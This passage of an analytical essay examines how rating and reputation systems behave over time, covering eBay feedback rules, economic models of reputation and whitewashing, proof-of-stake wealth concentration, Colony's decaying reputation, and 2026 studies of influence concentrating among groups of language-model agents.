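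eBay also stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers in May 2008, because buyers had kept quiet about bad sales for fear of retaliation. A simple comparison of sellers before and after that month therefore can't isolate the effect of the 12-month window.

### One bad sale under three rules

Suppose a seller gets ten ratings a month for five years, all positive except the last, and only positive ratings after that. The table compares a lifetime percentage, a 12-month window and exponential decay, in which each month's ratings count 11/12 as much as the next month's. The window and the decay both give the record a total weight of about 120 ratings.

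| Time since the bad sale | Lifetime | 12-month window | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.83% | 99.17% | 99.17% |
| 6 months | 99.85% | 99.17% | 99.51% |
| 12 months | 99.86% | 100% | 99.71% |
| 24 months | 99.88% | 100% | 99.90% |

eBay expected the window to soften the effect of a single bad transaction. For this seller it makes the initial drop five times as large, though the drop then disappears after a year.

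The total penalty is the sum of the monthly drops. Under the 12-month window, a seller stays 0.83 points below a perfect score for 12 months, which adds up to 10 points. Exponential decay also eventually adds up to 10, as does a 24-month window, which halves the drop but doubles its duration. Under the lifetime percentage, the total over the next five years is about 18 points for a seller who has been trading for one year, 7 for one who has been trading for five years and 4 for one who has been trading for ten. The lifetime rule therefore gives established sellers the least reason to be careful.

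### Why a secure seller can coast

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this problem arises more generally. In their model, one seller stays in business indefinitely and faces a sequence of buyers, each of whom buys once. Buyers see the seller's whole record, but it is noisy, so a careful seller sometimes gets a bad result. Buyers think the seller may be a committed type, who always makes an effort, or an ordinary type, who does so only when it is profitable.

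1. At first, an ordinary seller gains by imitating a committed one, because good results make buyers more trusting.
2. As the record grows, buyers' beliefs settle and each new result changes them less.
3. A small lapse then costs the seller almost nothing, so the seller starts to lapse.
4. The lapses add up, and buyers eventually learn that the seller is ordinary.

For example, suppose a sale goes badly 5% of the time when the seller makes an effort and 20% of the time when the seller doesn't, and buyers believe the seller either always makes an effort or never does. If they think there is a 50% chance that the seller always does, one bad sale lowers that to 20%. If they start at 99.9%, it falls only to 99.6%.

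An ordinary seller can't simply keep making an effort forever. If buyers expected both types to behave identically, a bad result would tell them nothing about the type, so it would not reduce their trust. The seller would then have no reason to avoid bad results. (This argument covers the simple case in which buyers respond only to their current belief about the seller's type. The full proof is more general.)

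The result depends on buyers observing effort imperfectly. If they could observe it perfectly, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could sustain a reputation permanently. The result also concerns the long run, and a sufficiently patient seller can still earn, on average over the whole relationship, nearly as much as one who could make a binding promise of good service.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty, such as a chance that the seller's type changes. Limiting the record can have a similar effect, because buyers never become sure enough to ignore the latest results.

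### Records that keep sellers working

In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) studied a market where a central body sees every past result but shows buyers only a rating. Ekmekci proved that a system with a finite number of ratings can keep the seller's expected payoff close to that of a fully trusted seller after any history. This requires buyers to start out believing that the seller may be committed. Otherwise, hiding information doesn't improve what the seller can achieve.

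A site might show three grades and sometimes lower a seller's grade after a bad sale. Buyers would not know whether a seller had held the top grade for a month or ten years, so a downgrade would hurt a new top-grade seller as much as a long-standing one.

A short record can also encourage sellers to exploit it. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles*, modelled buyers who see only the last few periods of a seller's record. An opportunistic seller who has just cheated behaves well until the offence drops out of the record, then cheats again. Buyers who can still see the offence know the seller is opportunistic, but they trust the seller more and more because they know the seller is working towards a clean record. Their purchases help build the record that misleads a later buyer.

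If buyers see only a seller's last 12 sales, and the seller cheats whenever all 12 are clean, one sale in 13 is bad. With a record of 100 sales, one in 101 would be. A longer record makes this kind of cheating rarer, but in a noisy market it also weakens the effect of each new result.

In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) looked for the number of past sales to average over that makes honesty worthwhile for the widest range of sellers. The best number depends on the sellers, because averaging over more sales tends to make patient sellers more honest but high-quality sellers less honest.

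The answer depends partly on how buyers react to the percentage. If a seller's income falls in proportion to it, the total penalty for a bad sale is the same under every window, as in the example above, but comes sooner under a short one. Suppose instead that buyers pay an extra $20 a month in total to a seller with a perfect score, and nothing extra to anyone else. One bad sale then costs a seller who values future income in full $60 under a three-month window and $240 under a 12-month window. For a seller who values each month's income 30% less than the previous month's, the penalties are about $31 and $46, so the longer window raises the penalty by only about half instead of quadrupling it.

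Rewarding only a perfect score also gives a seller little reason to be careful after the first bad rating. If old ratings expire, another bad sale the next day delays the return to a perfect score by only one day. Under a lifetime percentage, the score can never be perfect again, so the seller has no reward left to protect.

In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2020) solved for the rating that gets the most effort from a worker whose ability employers are trying to judge. The best rating is a weighted sum of past results, with weights that combine two decaying processes rather than following a fixed window or a single exponential decay. Hörner and Lambert describe one process as reflecting the rater's belief about the worker and the other the worker's preferences.

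An impatient worker responds mainly to rewards that arrive soon, which favours basing the rating on recent results. But a rating based on only a few results is noisy, so employers would give it little weight.

The combined weights can become negative. As an illustration, let a result from k months ago have a weight of

2 × 0.8ᵏ − 0.9ᵏ.

A new result has a weight of 1. The weight falls to about 0.3 after three months, almost zero after six months, and −0.14 after a year. A good month therefore eventually lowers the rating, because the worker is judged partly against his or her own past results. Hörner and Lambert found that more effort can reduce some future ratings, though not all. Such a formula may motivate workers well, but it would be hard to explain to them.

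### What sellers did after a bad rating

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) uses the histories of individual eBay sellers from the years when a seller's rating percentage covered their lifetime on the site. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, the growth would raise sales by 63% and the decline would cut them by 57%.

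Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales than the first, and they arrived 25% faster. This fits the idea that sellers try less once they have lost a perfect record, although buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has a negative rating. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average, as we would expect if some stopped protecting a reputation they no longer needed.

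These seller histories are observational, so the first negative rating may not have caused the whole drop. A seller whose service was already getting worse could lose customers and receive that rating at about the same time.

The percentage also misses dissatisfied buyers who leave no feedback. According to eBay's *Seller ratings*, a score of 99.5% means that 99.5% of the buyers who left feedback had a positive experience. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found an average score of 99.3% and a median of 100% in the data they analysed, so the score barely distinguished one seller from another. When they instead divided positive ratings by all transactions, the average was 64%.

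Chicago Booth illustrates the difference with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. Seller A has made 120 sales and seller B 150. Both score 99% on the ordinary measure, but about 83% of A's sales and 66% of B's received a positive rating. Nosko and Tadelis tested this second measure by changing eBay's search ranking for some shoppers. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *An eBay experiment found seller feedback could do more when buyers left* that favouring sellers who scored well on it led shoppers to better sellers and made them more likely to buy on eBay again. This matters to a site because a buyer who has trouble with one seller may stop buying from all of them.

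eBay has since started to fill in the missing ratings itself. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* announced that from the end of April 2025, UK sellers would automatically receive a positive rating for an order that arrived on time with tracking and caused no reported problem. eBay waits seven days after delivery, and a buyer's own rating replaces the automatic one. US sellers have had the same arrangement since September 2025, according to Steiner (2026), in *eBay Automated Feedback Gives Amazon Sellers Ideas*.

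If every silent sale in the Chicago Booth example qualified for an automatic rating, A would have 99.2% and B 99.3%, so the seller with more silent buyers would now have the higher rating. Some silent buyers are satisfied, and the tracking data provide evidence about delivery. But a late parcel is easier to detect automatically than a misleading description that the buyer never reports. 3Dsellers' *eBay Feedback Policy Update [2025]* (2025) reports that only about one in three buyers leave feedback. At that rate, automatic ratings could cut the effect of one negative on a seller's percentage by up to two thirds. Buyers can hide the automatic ratings.

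### Helping newcomers get a first rating

eBay first offered automatic ratings to sellers with ten or fewer ratings, 3Dsellers notes. If one buyer in three leaves feedback, a newcomer needs about 30 sales to collect ten ratings. With automatic feedback, ten trouble-free sales can be enough. This speeds up the record but doesn't help a newcomer who can't find a first buyer.

Pallais (2014) tested a more direct remedy in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*. On oDesk, a freelance site now part of Upwork, 3,767 people applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs. Pallais hired 952 of them at random and posted public ratings of their work, some brief and some detailed. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers among them earned nearly three times as much as inexperienced workers in the control group. More detailed ratings also improved workers' later prospects.

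Because Pallais chose workers at random, the ones she hired were no better on average than the ones she did not. Employers had avoided these workers because they lacked a record, as in the selective feedback described in the first section. An employer who tries an unknown worker bears the whole risk, while any employer can use the resulting rating. Employers therefore try too few newcomers, and a platform that pays for some first jobs can correct this. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

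A platform can also help newcomers by taking an advantage, such as a badge, away from incumbents. In a 27-day experiment with 598,772 users of a freelance site, summarised in Platform Papers' *One Badge, Many Winners*, showing a badge increased clicks on the services that had earned it. In 2009 eBay replaced its PowerSeller badge with a Top Rated Seller badge that was harder to get. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) compared hundreds of product categories and found that more new sellers entered those where the change had removed more badges.

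Their explanation is that a newcomer without a badge looked less suspicious once many good incumbents had none either. The stricter badge also became more valuable to sellers who could expect to earn it. After the change, a larger share of entrants were of very high or very low quality. Unlike a complete reset, the higher standard let the best incumbents keep their advantage.

*Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) studies how to attract new firms to a market. In the model, firms pay to enter without knowing whether their own quality is high or low. Consumers crowd into the best-rated firms, which can't serve everyone, while new firms wait for customers and ratings. The best-rated firms also get the most new reviews, although they would prefer none, because more good reviews wouldn't increase their sales and bad ones could make them lose their position.

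Vellodi compares policies that ignore some share of a firm's new reviews, depending on its rating, and finds that the best one gives firms tenure. Once a firm's rating is high enough, the site stops adding reviews, so the firm keeps its rating and sells at full capacity for as long as it stays in business. Some low-quality firms get tenure by luck, but consumers gain overall because more firms enter in the hope of tenure, which lets the market serve more consumers.

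This policy deliberately creates lock-in to reward firms for entering. It works in the model because a firm's quality never changes and doesn't depend on effort. On eBay, a seller with a permanent top rating could stop packing items carefully. Tenure also loses its advantage if firms can set their own prices, because a new firm can then attract customers by charging less. Vellodi finds that it is best to use every review in that case.

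### Whitewashing and cheap identities

A bad rating can only punish a seller who keeps the account that received it. Suppose a bad rating costs a seller $50 a month for the 12 months it stays visible, or $600 in total. If a new account would cost only $200 in lost sales before buyers came to trust it, the seller will open a new account, so the real penalty is $200. In general,

penalty = the smaller of (cost of waiting for the record to clear) and (cost of starting again).

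A fraud that brings in $300 is therefore profitable, and lengthening the window to two years would make no difference. To deter this fraud, the market must treat newcomers badly enough that starting again costs at least $300. Honest newcomers bear the same cost, because buyers can't tell them from returning cheats.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large population whose members meet at random and can either cooperate with or exploit each other. People join and leave over time, can take a new name for free, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members until they have built a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation.

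A market with free identities therefore can't both forgive old offences quickly and trust newcomers immediately. In the example, a three-month window would cut the cost of waiting to $150. Few sellers would then whitewash, but a fraud worth $160 would be profitable. A reset that wiped every record and treated everyone as a trusted newcomer would remove the penalty altogether.

Measures that help newcomers have the same limit. If a platform pays for every new account's first jobs, a cheat can collect the subsidy repeatedly by opening new accounts. Automatic positive ratings make a new eBay account valuable sooner, although the seller still has to complete real deliveries to earn them. The problem is worse with software agents whose owners can replace an identity at almost no cost.

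Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to keep people from escaping a bad record by changing names. An entry fee makes a new identity expensive, so people can trust newcomers from the start, but it shuts out honest people who expect to trade too little to recover the fee. The second option is a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. An issuer would give each person only one name for a given market, using encryption so that even the issuer could not connect the name to the person. Honest newcomers would then no longer be distrusted because of other people's name changes. But a person with a damaged record could not get a second name, so how soon they got another chance would depend on how far back the record went.

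## Stake and reputation on blockchains

Most blockchains let anyone open any number of accounts. One vote per account would give control to whoever opened the most, so accounts on many blockchains are weighted by something costly. Under proof of stake, the computers that maintain the chain, called validators, hold coins as their stake, and each validator's weight is its share of the total stake. The network picks one validator at random, with probability proportional to stake, to add the next block of transactions, and pays it in new coins.

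Stake is only partly a track record, because people can also buy coins. But under proof of stake, each reward raises a validator's chance of earning the next one, and in the simplest version the other validators earn nothing that round. Proof of stake therefore combines selective feedback with self-reinforcing influence, and is simple enough that its results can be calculated exactly.

### How two equal validators end up unequal

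Suppose two equally reliable validators, A and B, start with R coins each, and every block pays a fixed reward of R coins. A wins the first block with probability 1/2. If it does, it holds two thirds of the coins and wins the second block with probability 2/3. So A wins both blocks with probability 1/3, B wins both with probability 1/3, and they win one each with probability 1/3.

The same pattern holds after n blocks. Any particular order of results in which A wins k times has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying these gives 1/(n + 1), so every number of wins from 0 to n is equally likely. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one of the two holds more than 90%.

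For other stakes, a similar calculation shows that A's long-run share x follows a Beta(S/R, S/R) distribution. Its density is proportional to

(x(1 − x))^(S/R − 1),

and its standard deviation is 1/(2√(2S/R + 1)). That is 29 percentage points when S = R, 11 when S = 10R, and 1.1 when S = 1,000R. If the reward is larger than the starting stakes, the most likely results are close to 0 and 100%.

This is the urn model from the first section. Luck alone decides how the stake is split, and later events are unlikely to undo the winner's lead because the reward stays fixed while the total stake grows. With S = R, one reward after 1,000 blocks moves a validator's share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

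### Reward schedules

*Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) points out that nobody's expected share of the coins changes under proof of stake, although critics often say that it makes the rich richer. If ten investors hold one coin each and the reward is one coin, an investor's share rises by 9/110 with probability 0.1 and falls by 1/110 with probability 0.9, so the expected change is zero. A rich investor wins more often, but their share also falls by more when somebody else wins.

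Roşu and Saleh also conclude that poorer investors have more stable shares, which is true in percentage points but not relative to the starting share. If the initial coins equal 1,000 rewards, the long-run standard deviation is 0.3 points for an investor who starts with 1% and 0.9 points for one who starts with 10%. That is almost a third of the poorer investor's starting share but less than a tenth of the richer one's. Tang (2022), in *Stability of Shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol*, measures this relative change and finds that small investors have the least stable shares. In a large network, someone who starts with coins worth one reward has a 39% chance of losing at least half of their share and a 14% chance of at least doubling it. If someone starts with a tiny fraction of one reward, their share will almost certainly shrink towards zero.

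*Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (Fanti, Kogan et al., 2018) considers what would have happened if Bitcoin had used proof of stake. Bitcoin began with 50 coins and paid 50 per block, so a party with a third of the initial coins would have ended up with a share drawn from Beta(1/3, 2/3), probably close to nothing or close to everything. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin actually uses, the chance of winning a block depends on computing power, and winning does not automatically bring more of it. A party that keeps a third of the computing power therefore earns about a third of the rewards in the long run.

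Fanti and colleagues found that, among schedules that pay out a given total over a given number of blocks, a geometric one produces the least variation in shares. Under this schedule, each reward is the same fraction of the coins in existence. This avoids large rewards early on, when a single win would matter most. In the Bitcoin example, it cuts the standard deviation after 1,000 blocks from 33 percentage points to 10.

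The advantage disappears if the schedule continues. Roşu and Saleh simulated two equal investors with 100 coins in total, under a constant reward of one coin and under a geometric schedule that pays the same 1,000 coins over the first 1,000 blocks. Fanti and colleagues' formulas give these standard deviations for that case, in percentage points:

| Blocks | Constant reward | Geometric reward |
|---|---|---|
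| 1,000 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| 25,000 | 5.0 | 18.3 |

Tang shows that under a geometric schedule that never ends, one investor ends up with the entire stake. Each investor's chance of being the one who does equals their initial share.

A designer can limit the role of luck by starting with many coins relative to the reward. Fanti and colleagues mention a 2018 lawsuit alleging that Ripple Labs created all 100 billion of its coins at the start, and note that a large initial pool can make shares more stable. But stable shares preserve whatever distribution the founders chose. Under Roşu and Saleh's result, a newcomer who buys 1% of the coins can expect to keep 1%, however good a validator it is.

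Small investors can also make their income depend less on luck by joining a stake pool, which acts as one validator and divides its rewards. By Fanti and colleagues' formula, an investor with 1% of the stake who joins a pool with 20% reduces the standard deviation of their share to a fifth of what it would be alone. But the pool's operator adds blocks for all its members, so pooling concentrates control even as it makes their wealth more equal.

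*Approach to Alleviate Wealth Compounding in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2022) proposes paying all validators for every block. Half of the new coins go to the chosen validator, and half go to all validators in proportion to their initial stakes. After a lucky streak, shares tend back towards their starting values. This prevents luck from locking in an advantage, but it makes the starting distribution even harder to change.

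Tang also models a network that newcomers can join. Each round, the network draws a coin as if θ extra coins belonged to people who have not joined yet. If it draws one of those, a new investor joins and gets the reward. With a constant reward and θ equal to 10% of the initial coins, the founders keep 91% of all coins on average in the long run, because the chance of drawing a newcomer falls as the total grows. Issuing coins equally loses its effect for the same reason if the amount issued stays fixed.

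Evidence from real currencies is limited. Roşu and Saleh cite a 2018 study by Felix Irresberger of three proof-of-stake currencies, in which concentration stayed close to its initial level except when the network changed suddenly. All these models also assume that validators follow the rules. Fanti and colleagues found that validators who strategically withhold blocks to gain extra rewards benefit more under proof of stake, because the extra rewards compound. They also found that a geometric schedule does not prevent this.

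### Why forgetting leads to monopoly

Decay can remedy a lucky early lead when the system scores every agent in every round, as algorithms that combine expert advice do, but it strengthens the lead when only the chosen agent earns points.

Let x be A's share of the points, and suppose the system gives each job to an agent with probability equal to its share. After decay, the points for the latest job make up a fraction a of the total. Then x becomes

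- (1 − a)x + a if A gets the job, which has probability x
- (1 − a)x if another agent gets it, which has probability 1 − x.

The average of the two is x, so A's expected share never changes. But its actual share cannot settle anywhere between 0 and 1, because each job keeps moving it by a similar amount. We can measure how far the system is from monopoly by x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at an equal split and 0 when one side has everything. Squaring the two outcomes and averaging gives

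expected new x(1 − x) = (1 − a²) × old x(1 − x).

The expected value shrinks towards zero, so A ends up with everything or nothing. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, report a stronger theorem by H. Rubin. In a Pólya urn that discounts the past, every draw after some point has the same colour.

A geometric reward is the same process. If each reward is a fraction ρ of the existing coins, the new coins make up a fraction a = ρ/(1 + ρ) of the new total. This kind of inflation is equivalent to decay, as the first section showed.

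Monopoly can take a long time to develop. If a is 1%, a result loses half its influence in 69 rounds, but x(1 − x) takes about 6,900 rounds to halve. Doubling the length of memory makes monopoly take four times as long to develop.

Decay can also shut out a better newcomer. Suppose a newcomer starts with 1% of the points and earns 5% more points per job than the incumbent. Without decay, it eventually takes nearly all the weight, but each tenfold increase in its odds takes about 10²⁰ times as many rounds. With decay at a = 1%, one of the two takes nearly all the weight much sooner, but the newcomer has only about a 9% chance of being the one that does. Otherwise its share shrinks to nothing, usually because it went too long without a job. At a = 0.1%, its chance rises to about 60%. These figures are approximate, but they show why a system with selective feedback needs a long memory unless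 it has another way to keep newcomers from being shut out.

### How much random trial is enough

One way is to assign a fraction f of the jobs at random, with equal chances for both agents. A then gets a job with probability (1 − f)x + f/2, and its expected share moves towards one half by af(1/2 − x) per round. Luck pushes the share away from one half, with a variance of about a²x(1 − x) per round. When a and f are small, the two effects balance at a long-run distribution of approximately

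Beta(f/a, f/a).

The exact long-run variance of this process is 1/4 divided by 1 + 2(1 − a)f/a, while the Beta distribution gives 1/4 divided by 1 + 2f/a. With both a and f at 1%, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 29.0 and 28.9 percentage points. The formula also agrees with the Wright–Fisher model from genetics, in which each generation copies M genes at random from the previous one, and each copy mutates into the other type with probability u. That model's long-run distribution is approximately Beta(2Mu, 2Mu). Matching the random variation requires M = 1/a², and matching the pull towards one half requires u = af/2, so 2Mu = f/a.

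The table shows what this means for two equally good agents when a is 1%.

| Jobs assigned at random | Standard deviation of A's share | Time one agent holds over 90% | Rounds for an expected lead to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 points | All, in the end | Never |
| 0.1% | 46 points | 81% | 69,000 |
| 1% | 29 points | 20% | 6,900 |
| 2% | 22 points | 6% | 3,500 |
| 10% | 11 points | Almost none | 690 |

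The share of jobs assigned at random, f, should be well above the rate at which the system discounts past jobs, a. With two agents, if f is smaller than a, one agent or the other has a near-monopoly most of the time. The track record covers roughly the last 1/a jobs, so it includes about f/a randomly assigned jobs, and that number should be well over one. With K agents, the threshold for f rises to about aK/2, which is 5% for ten agents when a is 1%.

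Even above the threshold, a lead lasts far longer than the results that produced it count. With 10% random trials, an expected lead takes 690 rounds to halve, ten times the half-life of a single result, because the incumbent still gets most of the other jobs and so replaces the points it loses. Besides random trials, a recurring allowance can keep a newcomer competing by paying for the tests it needs.

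Another possibility is to draw two names for each job, with replacement. If the names differ, both agents do the work and each earn a point. If they match, that agent works alone and earns one point. An agent with 10% of the weight gets 16% of the new points. Pemantle and Skyrms use this rule in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models* as an example of a process that pulls shares towards the middle. With decay, the process still ends in monopoly, but the expected wait grows exponentially with 1/a rather than with the square of 1/a.

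The same contrast appeared in their simulations of six agents who repeatedly chose partners for groups of three. In theory, the six always split into closed groups eventually if they discount the past. When they forgot 40% of the past each round, 994 of 1,000 runs had split within a million rounds. At 30%, only 13 had, and at 20%, none had. A designer who simulates such a system could therefore mistake slow failure for stability, although with a long enough memory the difference may never matter in practice.

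### Colony

Colony is a protocol for running organisations, called colonies, on the Ethereum blockchain. *Colony Technical White Paper* (Rea, Kronovet and colleagues, 2018) describes a voting system based on reputation, which members earn when the colony pays them for work in its own token. A payment of ten tokens normally brings ten points of reputation. Members can sell tokens but not reputation. Points earned in one department also count in the departments above it.

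In Colony, every member's reputation halves every 90 days, in small hourly steps so that nobody gains by timing their work. Colony's documentation gives the half-life as 600,000 blocks, or about three and a half months. The actual time depends on how fast the chain produces blocks. At 12 seconds per block, 600,000 blocks take 83 days.

Rea and colleagues want reputation to decay so that it reflects recent work and does not create a permanent "reputation aristocracy". Decay also limits how much changes in the token's price affect reputation. If the token becomes ten times as valuable, a colony may pay a tenth as many tokens for the same job, and without decay the early workers would keep ten times as much reputation per job as later ones.

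Colony passes both of the first section's tests if work is equally available to everyone. A newcomer who earns as much as a long-standing member has half as much reputation after 90 days and 90% as much after 300. If the long-standing member stops working when the newcomer starts, the two have equal reputation after 90 days.

But members earn reputation only if they get paid work, and reputation can influence budgets and disputes over payment. As an extreme case, suppose a colony assigned equal tasks at random, with each member's chance proportional to their reputation. Its distance from monopoly, x(1 − x), would take about 32 years to halve with one task a day, 4.8 years with one a week, and about 16 months with one a month. A fixed half-life in days therefore suits a busy colony much better than a quiet one, where most of the evidence decays before enough has accumulated.

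Lock-in would be even more extreme in a new colony, where the first member to be paid would have what the white paper calls a "dictatorship" until somebody else earned reputation. Founders can therefore assign starting reputation to their colleagues, and after two years less than 0.4% of it remains. A new department uses the votes of the department above until it has at least 10% of that department's reputation.

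Decay also penalises people who are absent for reasons unrelated to their ability. A member who takes six months of parental leave loses three quarters of their reputation, and a founder may have almost none left by the time the colony earns money. This affects income as well as votes, because a member's part of any shared revenue depends on the geometric mean of their shares of tokens and reputation. A founder with 20% of the tokens but 0.1% of the reputation would receive 1.4%. Rea and colleagues suggest that colonies award extra reputation in such cases, but the current members would have to agree to dilute their own votes.

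The white paper argues for these effects but does not measure them, and it leaves the best decay rate to be determined from evidence from early colonies. *Reputation improvements*, a set of code changes that Colony's developers later proposed, would let each colony choose its own rate. Less active colonies could then make reputation decay more slowly, but whoever controls the setting could also use it to protect old reputation. De Filippi and colleagues warn that reputation on blockchains may create stronger inequalities than in other online communities, because it often carries formal political or economic power.

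### Counting a majority when votes fade

Decaying votes create another problem if a decision needs a fixed fraction of the total. *Three fixes, three new attacks*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, examines this problem for a blockchain that weights validators by computing work, staked coins and past contributions. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the weight support it. The designer wants inactive validators to count for less, so their weight decays until they send a heartbeat, a signal that they are online.

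Suppose staked coins, work and contributions each supply 100 units of voting weight. The designer might let only the weight from work and contributions decay, on the grounds that staked coins are still at risk. If a quiet period halves the weight from those two sources, coins supply 100 of the remaining 200 units, and their share of the vote rises from a third to a half. People who staked coins and did nothing more then gain influence relative to people who did the work.

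Decaying all three sources equally keeps their proportions constant, but it can halt the chain. If every validator's weight falls by 40%, only 180 units remain, so even a unanimous vote falls short of the 200 units required.

The obvious solution, requiring two thirds of the remaining weight (120 of 180), lets an attacker win by making others look absent. Suppose an attacker holds 75 units and suppresses the heartbeats of honest validators, who hold 225. Once the honest weight has decayed to 37, the attacker has 75 of 112 units, just over two thirds, and can finalise blocks alone.

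In the post's final version, the chain counts votes against the remaining weight or a fixed fraction of the original weight, whichever is larger. If that fraction is 60%, the total never falls below 180, so a block always needs at least 120 units and the attacker with 75 fails.

The floor only sets a compromise between the three gaps, although the post presents it as closing them all. The smallest group that can finalise a block holds two thirds of the floor, whether its members are the last honest validators online or attackers who have hidden everyone else. With a floor of 40%, 80 units are enough, so a coalition with 84 units, or 28% of the original weight, could finalise a block. The post claims that no coalition smaller than the floor fraction could do this.

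A low floor is also dangerous without an attacker. If a network failure splits the validators into two equal halves, the other half's weight decays on each half's copy of the chain. With a floor of 60%, each half has 150 units and needs only 120 to finalise a block, so the two halves can finalise contradictory blocks. Preventing this requires a floor above 75%, but the chain then stops whenever half the weight or less is present.

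Colony avoids part of this problem because everyone's reputation decays at the same rate, whether or not they are active, so decay alone never changes anyone's share. It also freezes reputations at the start of each vote. But the total still shrinks when little work is done, which makes new points more powerful. If a colony with 10,000 points is idle for two years, only about 36 points remain. A payment of 100 tokens would then give its recipient 73% of the vote.

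Requiring a minimum number of points for each decision would prevent such a takeover, but it would also leave an idle colony unable to decide anything. Rea and colleagues calculate that this eventually happens even without a minimum. After just over four years without activity in a large colony, rounding errors reduce every member's reputation to zero, and nobody can then create the tasks that would earn new reputation.

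## AI agents that choose one another by reputation

An AI agent's owner can copy it or replace its abilities in minutes, which is not possible with Colony's members because they are people. Some agents can already find others online, pay them for data or computing work, and leave public ratings. If agents choose partners by those ratings, an early lead could last for the reasons given in earlier sections, even though the owner may have since replaced the program that earned it.

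Two studies from 2026 found that influence concentrates in groups of language-model agents without an appointed leader, but neither isolated the effect of past success.

### Who gets attention in a growing network

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew networks from four agents to about 54 over 100 steps. There were two types of agent, which differed in their language model or the role their instructions gave them. At each step, the software picked three pairs of agents. The first agent in a pair wrote a paragraph asking the second to collaborate, and the second decided how much text, how many further rounds and how much reasoning to allow. In one task, the agents answered questions about passages of fiction, and each held only one of five excerpts. In the other, they debated topics such as whether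 language apps can make someone fluent.

The researchers measured a type's influence as the communication it sent divided by the communication it received. Larger or newer models usually had more influence. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash had more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B had more than Llama 3.1 8B. But an agent's role could matter more than its model. When all agents ran the same model, those told to explain had more influence than those told to verify, and proponents had more than opponents. These gaps persisted even when the verifiers and opponents ran the stronger model.

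Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this second pattern a glass-ceiling effect, because capable agents stay on the margins. Part of it may reflect the verifier's role, since a verifier has to read what others send. The preference for stronger models is also hard to interpret, because each agent saw the other's role and model name before deciding and may have recognised a strong model by name. The agents judged one another's sales pitches without ever seeing a record of results.

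The concentration was not entirely unprompted either, because the software picked the more prominent type more often. With the study's settings, a type's chance of being picked in a large network works out at about

0.8 × its share of past communication + 0.2 × its share of the agents.

This has the same form as fixed share, with 20% of the exposure allotted by headcount. If the agents had no preference between the types, an early lead would fade slowly. About 40% of a lead at step 10 would remain at step 100, and a lead at step 100 would halve by about step 570.

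Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain conditions, the two types' shares settle at a single equilibrium regardless of what happened early on. A lasting gap between the types would then come from the agents' persistent preferences. In the urn model, by contrast, early luck determines the final shares. The same roles also came out ahead with both Gemini and GPT models, so luck is unlikely to explain their lead.

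Among agents of the same type, prominence depends more on chance. The study found that a few agents had many more connections than they would in a standard random network, but that comparison assumes all agents are present from the start. In this experiment, the software picked uniformly within each type, so older agents had more chances to be picked. I estimate from the protocol's averages that a founding agent would receive about 12 requests in 100 steps, while one that joined halfway would receive about 3 in the remaining 50.

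The researchers also tested how the finished networks affected the agents' answers. They froze each network and let its agents exchange information for five rounds. Correct answers spread when the prominent agents were reliable, and false claims spread when they were unreliable. They then reduced the weight of messages that agents in the favoured role sent to agents in the other role. Truthful answers became modestly more common where the favoured agents were less reliable, and gradually less common where they were more reliable. Taking influence away from incumbents therefore helps only if the designer has separate evidence about who is reliable.

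### Concentration among identical agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) removed differences in ability by giving every agent in a group the same language model, tools and basic instructions. Their main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than today's best models. Groups of 8 to 512 agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks, in about 98,000 runs. The researchers tracked each claim an agent made and how others revised it, contradicted it, merged it with other claims or split off new subtasks from it.

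| Agents | Share of effort from the most active 10% | Effective number of contributors, as a share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 88% |
| 32 | 21% | 81% |
| 128 | 23% | 73% |
| 512 | 29% | 64% |

Venkatesh and Cui compare these figures with perfectly equal effort, but chance alone produces inequality. If 512 agents contributed at random and averaged five contributions each, the most active tenth would supply about 18% of the total. If they averaged one each, that tenth would supply about 30%.

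Better evidence is that agents were more likely to work on claims that had already attracted more activity. For GPT-4o-mini, the chance of choosing a claim was roughly proportional to its past activity to the power 0.16, so a claim with ten times the activity of another was about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen.

This reinforcement is much weaker than in the urn model, where ten times as many balls give ten times the chance. If one claim has had 100 units of activity and another has had 10, the first has 91% of past activity but would get only 59% of new activity, so its share would fall. With a fixed set of claims, a power below 1 makes the shares more equal over time. But the runs lasted only 20 steps, which left little time for an early lead to fade.

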